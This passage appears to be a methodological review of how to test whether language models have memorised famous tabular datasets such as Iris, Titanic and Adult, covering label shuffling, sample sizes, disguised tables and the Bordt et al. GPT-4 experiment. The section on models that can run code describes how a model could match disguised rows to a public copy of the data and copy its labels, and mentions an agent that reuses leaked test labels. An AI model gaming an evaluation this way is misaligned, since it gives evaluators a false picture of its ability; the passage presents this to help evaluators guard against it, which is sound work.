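If a model scores above chance when given no examples, some clue remains, but the model may not have recognised the dataset. In the Pima table, all eight features tend to be higher among women with diabetes, so a model that answers 1 whenever most of the standardised values are positive would beat chance without recognising the dataset. Reversing the sign of a random half of the columns removes this shortcut.

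Shuffling the labels among the examples removes the pattern linking inputs to labels but keeps the set of possible answers, their frequencies and the format. If accuracy stays well above chance, the model isn't relying on that pattern. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tried this on models that take audio and concluded that they mostly used the examples to learn which answers were possible and how to format them.

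Shuffling the labels once can leave much of the pattern in place. With ten examples from each of two classes, half of the labels stay correct on average, but about one shuffle in eleven leaves at least 14 of the 20 correct. The evaluator can average over many shuffles or mislabel exactly five examples of each class.

### How many test rows does this take?

An evaluator needs about 780 test rows to tell a true accuracy of 55% from guessing at 50%. With that many rows, a model that guesses will score between 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of runs, and a model with a true accuracy of 55% will score above that range in about 80% of runs. With 100 rows, the range for guessing widens to between 40% and 60%, and the 55% model would usually score inside it.

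The famous tables are often too small to detect accuracy slightly above chance. Guessing scores 50% only if the two classes are equally common, and the Pima table has 268 women with diabetes, so a balanced test set can have at most 536 rows. The smallest accuracy detectable with that many rows is about 56%. Iris has 130 flowers left once 20 are in the prompt, so the smallest detectable accuracy is about 45%, compared with 33% for chance.

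*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing two scores on the same rows, such as accuracy with correct and shuffled labels, that takes the pairing into account. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, which assume a bell curve, are unreliable below a few hundred questions. An exact binomial test is therefore safer for a dataset as small as Iris.

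### Leaving out a whole class

Another way to check whether a model recognises a dataset is to omit one class from the examples and see whether the model still predicts it. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki call this a memorisation probe and run it on 19 tables, two of them synthetic. In their main setup, the columns had numbers instead of names, but the values were unaltered. The model recovered many of the missing labels in Iris, Wine, the breast cancer table and a table for detecting forged banknotes, and they dropped all four from their main analysis. The input text for the whole probe cost about $85, so repeating it on a disguised table would be affordable.

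A model can infer the missing class from integer codes when the new rows look unlike the examples. This weakens the evidence most for the breast cancer and banknote tables, which have only two classes, because Garnelo and Czarnecki mentioned both class 0 and class 1 in the prompt. All four tables are easy to classify, so the new rows probably did look unlike the examples.

Iris is better evidence. When the examples contain only classes 0 and 1, the prompt doesn't mention a third class. A model that still labels nearly all the flowers correctly must have answered 2 for some of them, which suggests that it was using remembered information about the three species. An evaluator could test whether the model inferred the missing code instead by using a made-up table with four columns and three equally distinct classes. If the model fills in the missing code there too, it is inferring the code rather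 than remembering it.

### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising changes every number in a table but leaves many of its other properties intact. These are the ones that would identify Iris:

| Property | In Iris | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 150 rows, 4 features, 3 classes | Drop rows; drop or add a column |
| Class balance | 50 / 50 / 50 | Draw unequal numbers from each class |
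| Ties | Petal width has only 22 different values | Add noise before standardising |
| Ranks | The longest sepal still has the highest value | Add noise, which helps only a little |
| Correlations | 0.96 between petal length and petal width | Mix columns, as a rotation does |
| Row order | All *setosa*, then *versicolor*, then *virginica* | Shuffle the rows |

Repeated values can be very distinctive. Nearly half the women in the Pima table have an insulin value of 0, and standardising changes all of these zeros to about −0.69. Row order is the easiest property to check automatically. *PaMIR* requires the correlation between a row's position in the file and its target to be below 0.1 in absolute value. For Iris in its usual order, with the species numbered 0 to 2, the correlation is about 0.94.

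Renaming alone leaves all of these properties and the numbers unchanged. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) replaced the feature names, categories and classes of eight datasets with codes but kept the numeric values, missing entries and row order. Average error rose by only 1.1 percentage points, but the model may still have recognised the numbers, so this isn't good evidence that memory played little part.

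Most of these hiding methods can also damage the problem. Zhang and Coston could make heavy changes, such as randomly flipping 3% of the yes-or-no values in the job-training data, because they judged the models' code without running it. An evaluator who measures accuracy has to preserve the relationship between the features and the classes, because that relationship is the problem to be solved. In Iris, though, one class is well separated from two that overlap slightly, and that pattern alone may suggest which dataset it is.

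How much this matters depends on what the model sees. A prompt with 20 examples shows the number of columns and, if the evaluator samples in proportion to the classes, roughly how common each class is. It shows much less about ties and correlations. A model that receives the whole table, or can analyse it with code, has far more information.

### Models that can run code

A model that can run code could look up the answers in a public copy of the table. The scikit-learn library includes Iris, Wine and the breast cancer table, so the model wouldn't need the internet. It could standardise the public copy, find the public row closest to each disguised row, and copy its label.

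Reordering and reversing the columns would not prevent this. Four columns can appear in 24 orders, each with 16 combinations of normal and reversed columns, and a program can try all 384 arrangements almost instantly. Adding 1% noise would hardly help either, because the closest flower in the public dataset would nearly always be the original or another of the same species.

Nobody seems to have measured how often models do this with disguised tables, so this is an argument rather than an experimental result. Related evidence comes from other settings. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that the hidden labels for nearly all of MLE-bench's competitions could be recovered from public data. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an agent with standing instructions to check whether test rows also appear in the training file and, if more than half do, to reuse their labels. The paper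 doesn't measure how often this works.

The simplest precaution is to give the model no tools. If the test requires code, the evaluator can disconnect the internet, delete the data files that come with scikit-learn while keeping its learning algorithms, and record every command. Chan and colleagues also required agents to get their predictions from a separately trained model rather than from their own knowledge, and used GPT-4o to check the logs for violations.

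A model without internet access can still put a memorised table into its program, and GPT-4 could already write out the whole Iris dataset. So the evaluator should also search the code for long lists of numbers.

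## Comparing accuracy before and after: the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiment

A fall in accuracy on a disguised table is hard to interpret on its own, because accuracy might fall just as much on a table the model has never seen. Bordt and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tables that the models had at least partly memorised and five that they apparently had not. Both models and their scores are long out of date, but the design is still worth copying because newer models seem to have learned some of the same tables in training. The missing-class test in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* suggests this for Iris.

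### Five memorised tables and five novel ones

Each prompt contained 20 labelled rows, drawn at random in proportion to the class frequencies, followed by the row to classify. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always gave their most likely answer. Every table appeared in all four formats: original, perturbed (slightly different digits), task (reworded, with the dataset's name removed from the prompt) and statistical (no names or units). Each score took about 1,000 queries, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that repeating everything in the paper would cost about $1,000.

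They also trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on each table, choosing the settings by cross-validation (testing each setting on held-out parts of the training data). These baselines had far more than 20 rows to learn from, so their accuracy indicates how hard each table is but isn't a fair comparison for the language models.

The memorised group consists of Titanic, Adult, diabetes, Wine and Iris. Adult only half belongs there, because GPT-4 had memorised only its opening rows. The novel group took more work to assemble:

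- **FICO** is the credit-risk table whose owner kept the file off the open web.
- **Spaceship Titanic** is a synthetic table about the passengers of a fictional spaceship, which Kaggle released in 2022.
- **ACS Income** and **ACS Travel** come from the 2022 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Bordt and colleagues built both tables themselves. ACS Income is a modern counterpart of Adult.
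- **ICU** is a table of 102 patients and 10 features that they made from hospital data in a public archive, to have something about as small as the classic tables.

Some of the "novel" datasets were not strictly new. The hospital data had been public since 2018, and the version of GPT-4 in the main experiment was trained on text up to December 2023, well after the release of Spaceship Titanic. It could give that table's column names and typical values but could not reproduce its rows. Bordt and colleagues say that running the whole experiment on an older GPT-4 would have cost too much. They did test an older version on the original format, and its accuracy matched that of the newer one. The newer version also did no better on the memorisation tests than versions whose training data ended in 2021. Some exposure to the novel tables should make results for the two groups of datasets more alike,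 so it could hide a difference between them but is unlikely to have created one.

### GPT-4's scores

The last column gives logistic regression's accuracy on the original table:

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
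| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| *Memorised, mean* | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| ACS Income | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| ICU | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| FICO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| ACS Travel | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| *Novel, mean* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

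Most scores have a standard error of one to three points, but for ICU it is five because the table is small. The Titanic score in the statistical format is an estimate from the group's mean and could be off by about two points.

GPT-4 appears to perform as well as a conventional learner on the original tables. It beat logistic regression on Titanic and Iris and was 1.6 points ahead on average across the memorised group. Bordt and colleagues write that it won on three of the five, but their own results table shows two. On the novel tables, it never beat logistic regression and was five points behind on average.

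In the task format, GPT-4 was 4.8 points behind logistic regression on the memorised tables and 4.4 points behind on the novel ones, so it no longer had an advantage on the memorised tables. Bordt and colleagues remark that if they had not controlled for memorisation, they might have concluded that few-shot GPT-4 often outperforms traditional algorithms.

*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* compares small commercial language models with trained classical baselines on familiar tables, and argues that familiarity can only bias the results in the language model's favour. A win for a baseline, such as logistic regression's on Adult, is therefore more trustworthy than a win for the language model.

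### Subtracting one group's change from the other's

The evaluator can use the two groups to calculate what economists call a difference in differences, which is the change in accuracy in the memorised group minus the change in the novel group. The change in the novel group serves as an estimate of how accuracy on the memorised tables would have changed if the model had not memorised them.

With the means to three decimals, GPT-4 went from 0.892 on the original memorised tables to 0.828 in the task format, a loss of 6.4 points. On the novel tables it went from 0.686 to 0.692, a gain of 0.6. The same sum for the next step, from task to statistical, comes out quite differently:

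| Step | Memorised | Novel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to task | −6.4 | +0.6 | −7.0 |
| Task to statistical | about −9 | −12.2 | about +3 |

The loss in the first step would be expected if GPT-4 was recalling the tables. The task format keeps the meaning of every column, and the results on the novel tables suggest that rewording names or slightly changing numbers does not in itself lower GPT-4's accuracy, yet its accuracy fell on the tables it had memorised.

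In the second step, accuracy fell more on the novel tables than on the memorised ones, so recall can't be the main reason for the losses. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models rely on feature names and natural scales, which the statistical format removes. On this account, GPT-4 had been using world knowledge about incomes and patients, which 20 rows of coded numbers could not replace. In the statistical format it scored 0.63 on Adult and 0.62 on diabetes, below the roughly 0.76 and 0.65 it would have got by always choosing the more common class.

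GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the memorised tables between the original and statistical formats, and by nearly 12 on the novel tables over the same two steps. Most of the 15-point drop would therefore probably have happened even if GPT-4 had never seen the famous tables. Without the novel group, an evaluator could easily have blamed memorisation for the whole drop.

The intermediate formats matter for the same reason. *From Prompts to Trees* compares only an original and a coded version of each table. Accuracy also fell without the names on the six newer datasets it tested, two of them synthetic tables from a 2025 Kaggle series. The paper reasonably infers that memorisation of old benchmark records is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, because the coded version removes the dataset's identity and its meaning in a single step, the comparison doesn't show how much of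 the loss on the older tables came from recall.

### The spaceship table

Spaceship Titanic is the exception among the novel tables. GPT-4 scored 0.65 in the task format and 0.66 in the statistical format, and GPT-3.5 rose from 0.59 to 0.63. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the models had no world knowledge to lose, since the event is fictional and so are many of the variables, such as whether a passenger was in "CryoSleep".

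Without Spaceship Titanic, the average fall in the second step is larger, at 15.5 points for the other four novel tables compared with 12.2 for all five. The gain in the first step hardly changes, going from 0.6 points to 1.3. The conclusions therefore don't depend on whether an evaluator includes this table.

The exception, the spaceship table, is some evidence against the explanation that accuracy fell at the second step simply because GPT-4 can't read standardised numbers and X1-style names. If that were the whole problem, accuracy should have fallen on this table too. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single table, where GPT-4 was already 13 points behind logistic regression and so had less accuracy to lose.

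### How much depends on Titanic?

The 6.4-point loss in the first step is an average of very unequal changes. Titanic lost 16 points, half of the combined loss, while Wine lost 9, Iris 4, Adult 2 and diabetes 1.

Without Titanic, the memorised tables go from 0.875 to 0.835, a loss of 4.0 points, and the difference from the novel group shrinks from 7.0 points to 4.6. The difference keeps the same sign, but more than half of what remains comes from Wine. Wine's result is odd because its score rose again, from 0.87 to 0.90, in the statistical format, which disguises the data more. With standard errors of two or three points, that rise may well be noise, and if so, some of the earlier fall may be too.

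Combining the reported standard errors gives the seven-point difference an uncertainty of about two points, but this covers only the luck of which rows the model had to classify. With only ten tables, the luck of which tables ended up in each group is a bigger concern. A rough check is to split the ten tables into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways. Ten of these splits (4%) give a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Without Titanic, 7 of 126 splits do (nearly 6%). This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the groups differ.

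The result for Titanic is much more convincing than the average. GPT-4 scored 0.96, 17 points above logistic regression, although the recorded features only partly predict who survived. Fourteen of the 16 points disappeared in the perturbed format, which still named the dataset and kept all the columns but replaced the passengers' names and changed the numbers by about 1%. GPT-4 had memorised nearly all the passengers' names, so it could plausibly have looked up passengers by name. The replacement names may also have lacked titles such as "Master", but the table still included sex and age, so the loss of titles could hardly account for 14 points.

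### Memorised but not used

GPT-3.5's results complicate this account. An earlier version of the model could reproduce 194 of 250 Titanic rows, nearly as many as GPT-4, and each row includes whether the passenger survived. GPT-3.5 still scored only 0.81 on the original table and 0.77 in the task format. If it had memorised the answers, it mostly didn't use them when predicting. Its accuracy fell two or three points in the first step across all five memorised tables and stayed level on the novel ones.

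The results on the diabetes table support the same conclusion about GPT-4. The model could fill in almost every missing pedigree value, so it must have recognised nearly all the women from the rest of the row. If it had also recalled their labels, it would have scored close to 1. It scored 0.74, which was 0.04 below logistic regression, and its score fell by only 0.01 when the table was disguised.

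The memorisation tests can show an evaluator that a score might be inflated, but not by how much. Diabetes and Titanic had similar completion rates for near-unique values (97% and 94%), but the Diabetes score fell by 1 point and the Titanic score by 16. On Iris, logistic regression already classifies 97% of the flowers correctly, so recall can add almost nothing to the score.

### Other differences between the groups

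The memorised tables are older and generally easier, with logistic regression averaging 0.88 on them and 0.74 on the novel tables. Two of the memorised tables also have three classes. These differences might change how much rewording or rounding affects a model's accuracy, whether or not it has seen the tables.

Bordt and colleagues accept that the groups differ in more than exposure, but say it seems highly unlikely that the other differences could produce both the gap to logistic regression and the falls in accuracy between formats. They also grant that a model's accuracy might depend on small details such as the length of a feature name or the number of digits, but point out that the novel tables show little sign of this.

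I would expect the most serious version of this worry to be about room to fall.

Accuracy on the novel tables still had room to fall, since it dropped another 12 points in the next step. So it probably didn't hold steady just because it started at 0.69 rather than 0.89.

Adult and ACS Income are the most closely matched datasets across the two groups, because both use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the first step, GPT-4 lost two points on Adult and one on ACS Income, which is no real difference. This fits the recall explanation, because GPT-4 could recall little of Adult. It also means that the only pair with the same subject in both groups contributes almost nothing to the seven points.

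An experimenter could settle the question by choosing tables at random, adding them to a model's training data, and testing the model on both those tables and the ones left out. Bordt and colleagues say this design would have been better, but they could not use it with GPT-4. An evaluator who has only a finished model can at least look for more pairs like Adult and ACS Income.

### The same prompts with Llama and Gemma

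Bordt and colleagues later sent the same prompts, with the examples in the same order, to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Apart from Iris, neither model seemed to have memorised any whole table. If verbatim recall explained the entire drop in accuracy in the first step, these models should have lost very little accuracy on the other datasets.

| Model and tables | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
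|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, famous five | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama, famous five | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, famous five | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, other five | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama, other five | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Llama and Gemma declined in much the same way. From the original to the task version, Llama lost 3.0 points of accuracy on the famous tables and 0.8 on the "novel" ones, a difference of 2.2. Gemma lost 2.8 points on the famous tables. Its slight decline on the novel tables was not statistically significant, and Bordt and colleagues think it could be chance or a sign that some of those tables were in its training data. The novel tables were chosen with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mind, and Llama and Gemma are newer models.

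Most of the difference between GPT-4 and the other models came from Titanic. With the original table, Llama and Gemma both scored 0.81 and GPT-4 scored 0.96. In the task format, the three were within two points of each other. These comparisons are about as close as the experiment comes to showing how GPT-4 would have done on Titanic if it had not memorised the passenger data.

With Titanic left out, GPT-4 lost 4.0 points on the famous tables and the open models lost 3.0 each. Unlike the open models, GPT-4 could recite a good part of the Wine and diabetes files, but this seems to have made only about a point of difference. Reciting rows is therefore a good explanation for the loss on Titanic but a poor one for most of the rest.

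Weaker kinds of exposure might explain the rest. A model could have learned from many tutorials which values in Adult's columns go with a high income, without memorising any row, and the original spellings could help it recall this better than synonyms do. The multiple-choice tests by Silvestri and colleagues partly fit this idea. Of the famous tables they tested, only diabetes showed no contamination, and it is also the only one on which Llama and Gemma did not lose accuracy in the first step. But this match covers only four tables, and general knowledge could also have produced some of the signs of contamination.

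The other possible explanation for the lost accuracy is the change in wording and format. Llama's largest loss in the first step, six points, was on FICO, which is supposed to be novel. On Adult, Llama's accuracy held steady when the digits changed, then fell six points when the names and categories changed. Logistic regression lost no accuracy from the new names and categories, so the information was still in the table, but the new wording may have suited Llama less well.

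Of the famous tables, Iris is the one all four models had most plausibly memorised, although the evidence for GPT-3.5 was ambiguous. When only the digits changed, GPT-3.5 lost three points on Iris, GPT-4 and Llama each lost four, and Gemma lost seven, while the scores of both classical baselines did not change.

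## Separating recall from general knowledge, lost information and format effects

When an evaluator changes "glucose = 148" to "X2 = 8" on a scale from 0 to 9, several things change at once. A language model can no longer match 148 to a row it has memorised or compare it with the medical limit of 140. The table also contains less information, since readings of 148 and 165 both become 8. The prompt looks different too, and models can perform worse with one format than another even when the data is the same.

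A fall in accuracy can therefore come from lost recall, lost general knowledge, lost information or a change of format. Bordt and colleagues' comparison of memorised and novel tables mainly helps to identify the effect of recall. The other causes are easier to separate in several later studies, which changed fewer things at a time or used data with nothing to recall.

### What can a model infer without memory?

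*CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on publishing synthetic tables without exposing real people, tests Gemini 3.6 Flash's recall of the Adult dataset. Given the column names and the start of the first row, the model wrote out rows 2 to 25 exactly, including the census weights. It completed none of 25 rows from random places in the file and filled in none of 25 missing weights. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern.

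The model then had to fill in one missing category from the rest of a row, after seeing five examples. It gave the right income bracket for 21 of 25 people (84%). This isn't evidence of memory, because a gradient-boosted classifier that predicts income from the other columns is right 87% of the time. The model did no better than inference would allow on any other column in the test either. Most of its scores did beat always choosing the most common value, which the paper attributes to the model's knowledge of what the columns mean.

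Only accuracy above the classifier's is evidence of recall here, because a model need not have memorised a value that a classifier can infer. But the check is not very sensitive with 25 rows. The 95% interval for a score of 21 out of 25 is about 64% to 95%, and a model that had memorised one income label in ten would score only about one percentage point above the classifier.

### Names, task description or values?

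In *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, Kaihua Ding (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on 18 familiar tables. Most of the measurements came from 126 students on a graduate course, who each ran the same protocol on three of the tables. To look for contamination, Ding scored each table from 1 to 5 for how widely it appears in tutorials and public code. These scores were only weakly correlated (−0.13) with the models' error when the prompt contained no examples. With only 18 tables, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

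Ding then took six of the tables, three famous and three less so, and changed one part of the prompt at a time. Coding the feature names or making the task description generic had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing each number with its decile, labelled from 0 (low) to 9 (high), reduced performance far more. The language model fell towards chance on the tables where it had been beating chance. Logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUC.

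The logistic regression shows that the deciles keep most of the information a trained model needs, so coarser data alone can't explain the collapse. But the regression had learned from labelled rows what a glucose decile of 8 implies, and the language model had no such training. A doctor would also struggle to say whether a patient had diabetes if told only that her glucose was in the ninth of ten groups, and nothing about the other patients.

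The scoring may also have exaggerated the collapse. In the main experiments, the models output a class instead of a probability. If the probe worked the same way, a model that switched to answering "no" for nearly everyone would have an AUC close to 0.5, even if it could still rank patients by risk.

Ding's result leaves open whether the language model needed the exact values in order to recall the table or needed natural units in order to apply what it knew. Two versions between the exact value and the decile would help:

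| Glucose in the prompt | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| 148 | An exact match with the file, the medical limit, fine differences between patients |
| 149 | The medical limit, fine differences |
| About 155, the middle of the decile | The medical limit, coarse differences |
| 8, on a scale from 0 to 9 | Coarse differences only |

A drop in performance at 149 would suggest recall, while a drop at "about 155" would suggest that the model needs small differences between values. The last two versions contain the same information for a classical baseline, so a drop between them must come from the missing units or the new format.

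Ding's descriptions of the probe conflict. The abstract attributes the result to "recognizable feature-name semantics", while the section on the probe reports that names had little effect and attributes the result to exact values. The probe section is probably right, because it gives the most detail and the discussion and conclusion agree with it. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the experiment. Ding also gives conflicting accounts of whether the famous tables lost significantly more than the others. The probe section reports an extra loss of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.35. This would normally count as significant because the interval excludes zero, but the limitations section calls the difference "not significant".

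### The famous tables had more accuracy to lose

Ding rightly does not interpret the extra loss of 0.25 as a sign of contamination. The famous tables in the probe were also the ones where the language model started above chance, so it had more accuracy to lose on them.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 on a famous table and 0.55 on an obscure one, and with the deciles its AUC falls to 0.50 on both. It loses 0.30 on the famous table and 0.05 on the obscure one, a difference of 0.25. This matches the difference in Ding's probe, but the scores here were made up without any assumption about recall.

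One correction is to divide each loss by the starting score's distance from chance. In the example, both tables then lose 100%. This works badly when the starting score is close to chance, because a small error in a score like 0.55 greatly changes the percentage. Choosing famous and obscure tables with similar starting scores is safer. GPT-4's starting scores on Adult and ACS Income are close to similar.

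The choice of the six tables for the probe also matters. Fame barely predicted the model's skill across all 18 tables, but in the probe the model could handle only the famous ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking starting scores before they choose tables.

### Coded names with the original numbers

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen replaced the names with codes and had the language model write a classifier instead of labelling rows itself. A program picks up to 100 of 250 training rows, favouring those that the rules so far get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads them and writes one rule in Python. The program tests the rule on all 250 rows, keeps it if it helps, and prompts the model for another. On Adult, one rule predicts a high income for people who are married, are at least 30, have a bachelor's degree or more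 and work at least 40 hours a week.

The finished rules classify new rows without the language model, so the model can't look up a test row's label. It could still use remembered facts about the dataset, such as which cut-offs work well on Adult.

To test how much the model relied on background knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with codes such as a01 and v1. They ran each version on ten random training sets per table. The last column below is the error from always predicting the more common class, inferred from baselines that did so:

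| Table | Error, real names | Error, coded names | Change in points (standard error) | Always the common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water potability | 38.8% | 42.1% | +3.3 (1.2) | 39.0% |
| Telco churn | 22.2% | 24.9% | +2.7 (0.4) | 26.5% |
| COMPAS | 33.5% | 36.0% | +2.5 (0.5) | 45.1% |
| Adult | 17.6% | 19.7% | +2.2 (0.3) | 24.1% |
| Bank marketing | 11.3% | 12.4% | +1.1 (0.3) | 11.7% |
| HELOC | 33.1% | 33.3% | +0.2 (0.6) | 47.8% |
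| Stroke | 6.1% | 5.4% | −0.6 (0.3) | 4.9% |
| College | 19.0% | 16.8% | −2.2 (1.1) | 50.0% |
| *Mean* | 22.7% | 23.8% | +1.1 (0.2) | |

The average rise of 1.1 points is small, but so was the language model's advantage over a conventional search. With that search in place of the language model, the same procedure had an error of 23.1%, which codes shouldn't affect because the search ignores what names mean. The language model's error was slightly lower than this with real names and slightly higher with codes.

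Some of the changes are weak evidence about the model's knowledge. On the water table, the model barely beat a constant answer even with real names, so it had almost no skill to lose, and the codes led it to write rules that made its predictions worse. On the stroke table, both versions did worse than always predicting "no stroke", though the coded one was less bad. The rises on Telco, COMPAS and Adult are better evidence, because the model did much better than a constant answer on all three and the changes are several times their standard errors. The fall on College is only twice its standard error and could be chance.

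The rises on those three tables could reflect a loss of general knowledge, since a model can use names like "Contract" and "Month-to-month" to judge which customers are likely to leave. They could also reflect a loss of recall. The error rates can't show how much recall the codes removed, because the numeric values in the tables stayed the same. The first row of Adult presumably still contained 39, 77516, 13, 2174, 0 and 40, and a model that recognised those values could work out that a01 is age and make predictions as before.

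Research on other kinds of data suggests that hiding names may not be enough to prevent recall. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested models on datasets of molecules whose properties they had memorised. Stronger models could still identify the property when only its name was hidden, or when only its values were inverted and rescaled. Doing both suppressed much of the recall, but not all of it. A single distinctive number can also be enough to identify something whose name is hidden. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) gives the example of a gene with a coded name and mutations in 42% of colorectal cancers, a frequency that identifies it as KRAS. The paper advises analysts to list such clues in advance and then rescale, bin or delete them.

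Kumar and colleagues have cleaner evidence for general knowledge from a text dataset whose labels came out after the model's training cutoff. The task was to tell which economics abstracts on inflation used machine learning, and both the language model and the conventional search could test only whether particular words appeared. With 50 labelled abstracts, the language model's rules had an error of 13.6%, against 17.7% for the search. With 750, the search was slightly better, at 8.4% against 9.0%. The model can't have remembered the labels, so its advantage with 50 abstracts probably came from knowing which words suggest machine learning, and that knowledge helped less once there were enough examples to find the words by counting.

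### When the codes delete the answer

Coding can also remove a fact that the task requires. *From Prompts to Trees* gave the models no labelled examples, so nothing in the prompt showed what "Class 0" and "Class 1" stood for. On a table of brain tumours with two grades, the scores of three of the four models fell from 85–89% to 33–35%.

These scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the evaluator had swapped the two codes, 34% would have become 66%. The models could apparently still separate the grades to some extent but had the labels reversed. Drops like these make up a good part of the 20-point average loss in that experiment, and they are weak evidence about either recall or medical knowledge. One labelled example of each class would have shown the models which code stood for which grade.

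Text benchmarks show the same problem more plainly. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, studied anonymisation as a way to protect privacy. They tested five models on eleven benchmarks before and after replacing names, places and amounts with placeholders, using the same placeholder each time an item recurred. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, a benchmark that tests question answering from supplied documents. On most of the other benchmarks, it fell by eight points or less.

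Individual questions show how a placeholder can make the task impossible:

- A science question asks what happens in a solar eclipse. The right answer became "the Moon blocks LOC-1 from LOC-2", and nothing in the prompt says that these are the Earth and the Sun. The model chose another option.
- An economics question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today. With placeholders for both amounts, the model can't tell whether the euro rose or fell. It said that the euro fell.
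- A medical question had placeholders for three of its four answer options. The model had been wrong on the original, and its guess on the new version counted as correct.

A person would also have failed the first two questions, so the model's wrong answers aren't evidence that it had been reciting the benchmark. The medical question shows that a rise in score can be just as misleading as a fall.

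Placeholders reduce performance less when they keep different things distinct. Deußer and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, where it scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders and 0.52 when the same mark replaced everything. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. In a table, codes such as c0 and c1 are likewise better than labelling every category "hidden".

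For tables, a classical baseline would detect the kind of loss in the euro question but not the kind in the eclipse question, because it never used words like "Earth" and "Sun". To detect the second kind, the evaluator can ask someone who knows the subject but not the dataset whether the altered prompt contains enough information to answer.

### How much does an arbitrary name matter?

Even a change that removes nothing useful can alter a model's predictions. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured this with data they generated themselves, so there was no dataset to recall. The inputs had no real-world meaning either, so general knowledge couldn't help. Each target value was a weighted sum of ten random inputs plus a little noise:

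Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

The weights β were fixed numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini saw 10, 20 or 500 example rows and predicted Y for 1,000 new ones. The researchers then made changes that leave the problem as it was. They renamed "X0" as "First_Variable" and so on, reversed the order of the examples, or shuffled the columns in the same way in every row. The table shows how far the average error moved, as a percentage of its original size and ignoring direction:

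| Change | Bell-shaped inputs: 10 / 20 / 500 examples | Skewed inputs: 10 / 20 / 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| New variable names | 26% / 28% / 29% | 82% / 40% / 6% |
| Examples in reverse order | 34% / 26% / 10% | 69% / 32% / 2% |
| Columns in a new order | 3% / 0% / 12% | 1% / 9% / 11% |

In the most extreme case, the new names raised the error by 82%, from 0.87 to 1.59, the same as always answering with the average value of Y. They had apparently removed everything the model gained from the ten examples.

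Models can give slightly different answers to an identical prompt, so Liu and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice. The irrelevant changes altered the predictions significantly more than the repeat did in all but two settings, both with models that had been fine-tuned on the data. A random forest, which also involves chance, was far steadier. Reversing the order of its training rows changed its error by 0.15%, about as much as using a new random seed did.

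The 82% is probably not typical. Each figure for GPT-4o-mini comes from one set of examples and one alternative set of names, and changing the names had an effect of at most 3% on the smaller Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and it was predicting numbers, so the results include small shifts that wouldn't change a predicted class. But Zhang and colleagues found that renaming or reordering the answer options still changes many classifications by newer models.

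Ding's students found that writing rows as sentences instead of name–value pairs changed the error by a median of only 0.003. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because they counted both rises and falls as changes, while the two can cancel out in a median. A new format may make little difference on average and still move the score on one table by several points. An evaluator who disguises a single table once therefore can't tell whether a change in score comes from the format or from a loss of recall.

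### Renaming many times

As with class labels, the remedy is to assign the feature names at random several times and report the spread of scores as well as the average. If a model scores 74% with the real names and 70% with the first set of codes, but anywhere from 66% to 76% with further sets, the four-point loss is within the range that arbitrary names produce.

Comparing the real names with 19 random sets of codes gives a simple significance test. If the real names were no better than an arbitrary set, they would be equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so they would rank first only one time in 20. With 100 test rows and GPT-4.1 mini, the 20 runs would cost about 40 cents at the price per row that Ding reports.

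The original names are only one possible wording, so the evaluator should also test several sets of synonyms. Comparing results for the original names and the synonyms tests whether the exact wording matters, which would point to recall. To test whether meaning matters, the evaluator can compare the synonyms with several sets of codes.

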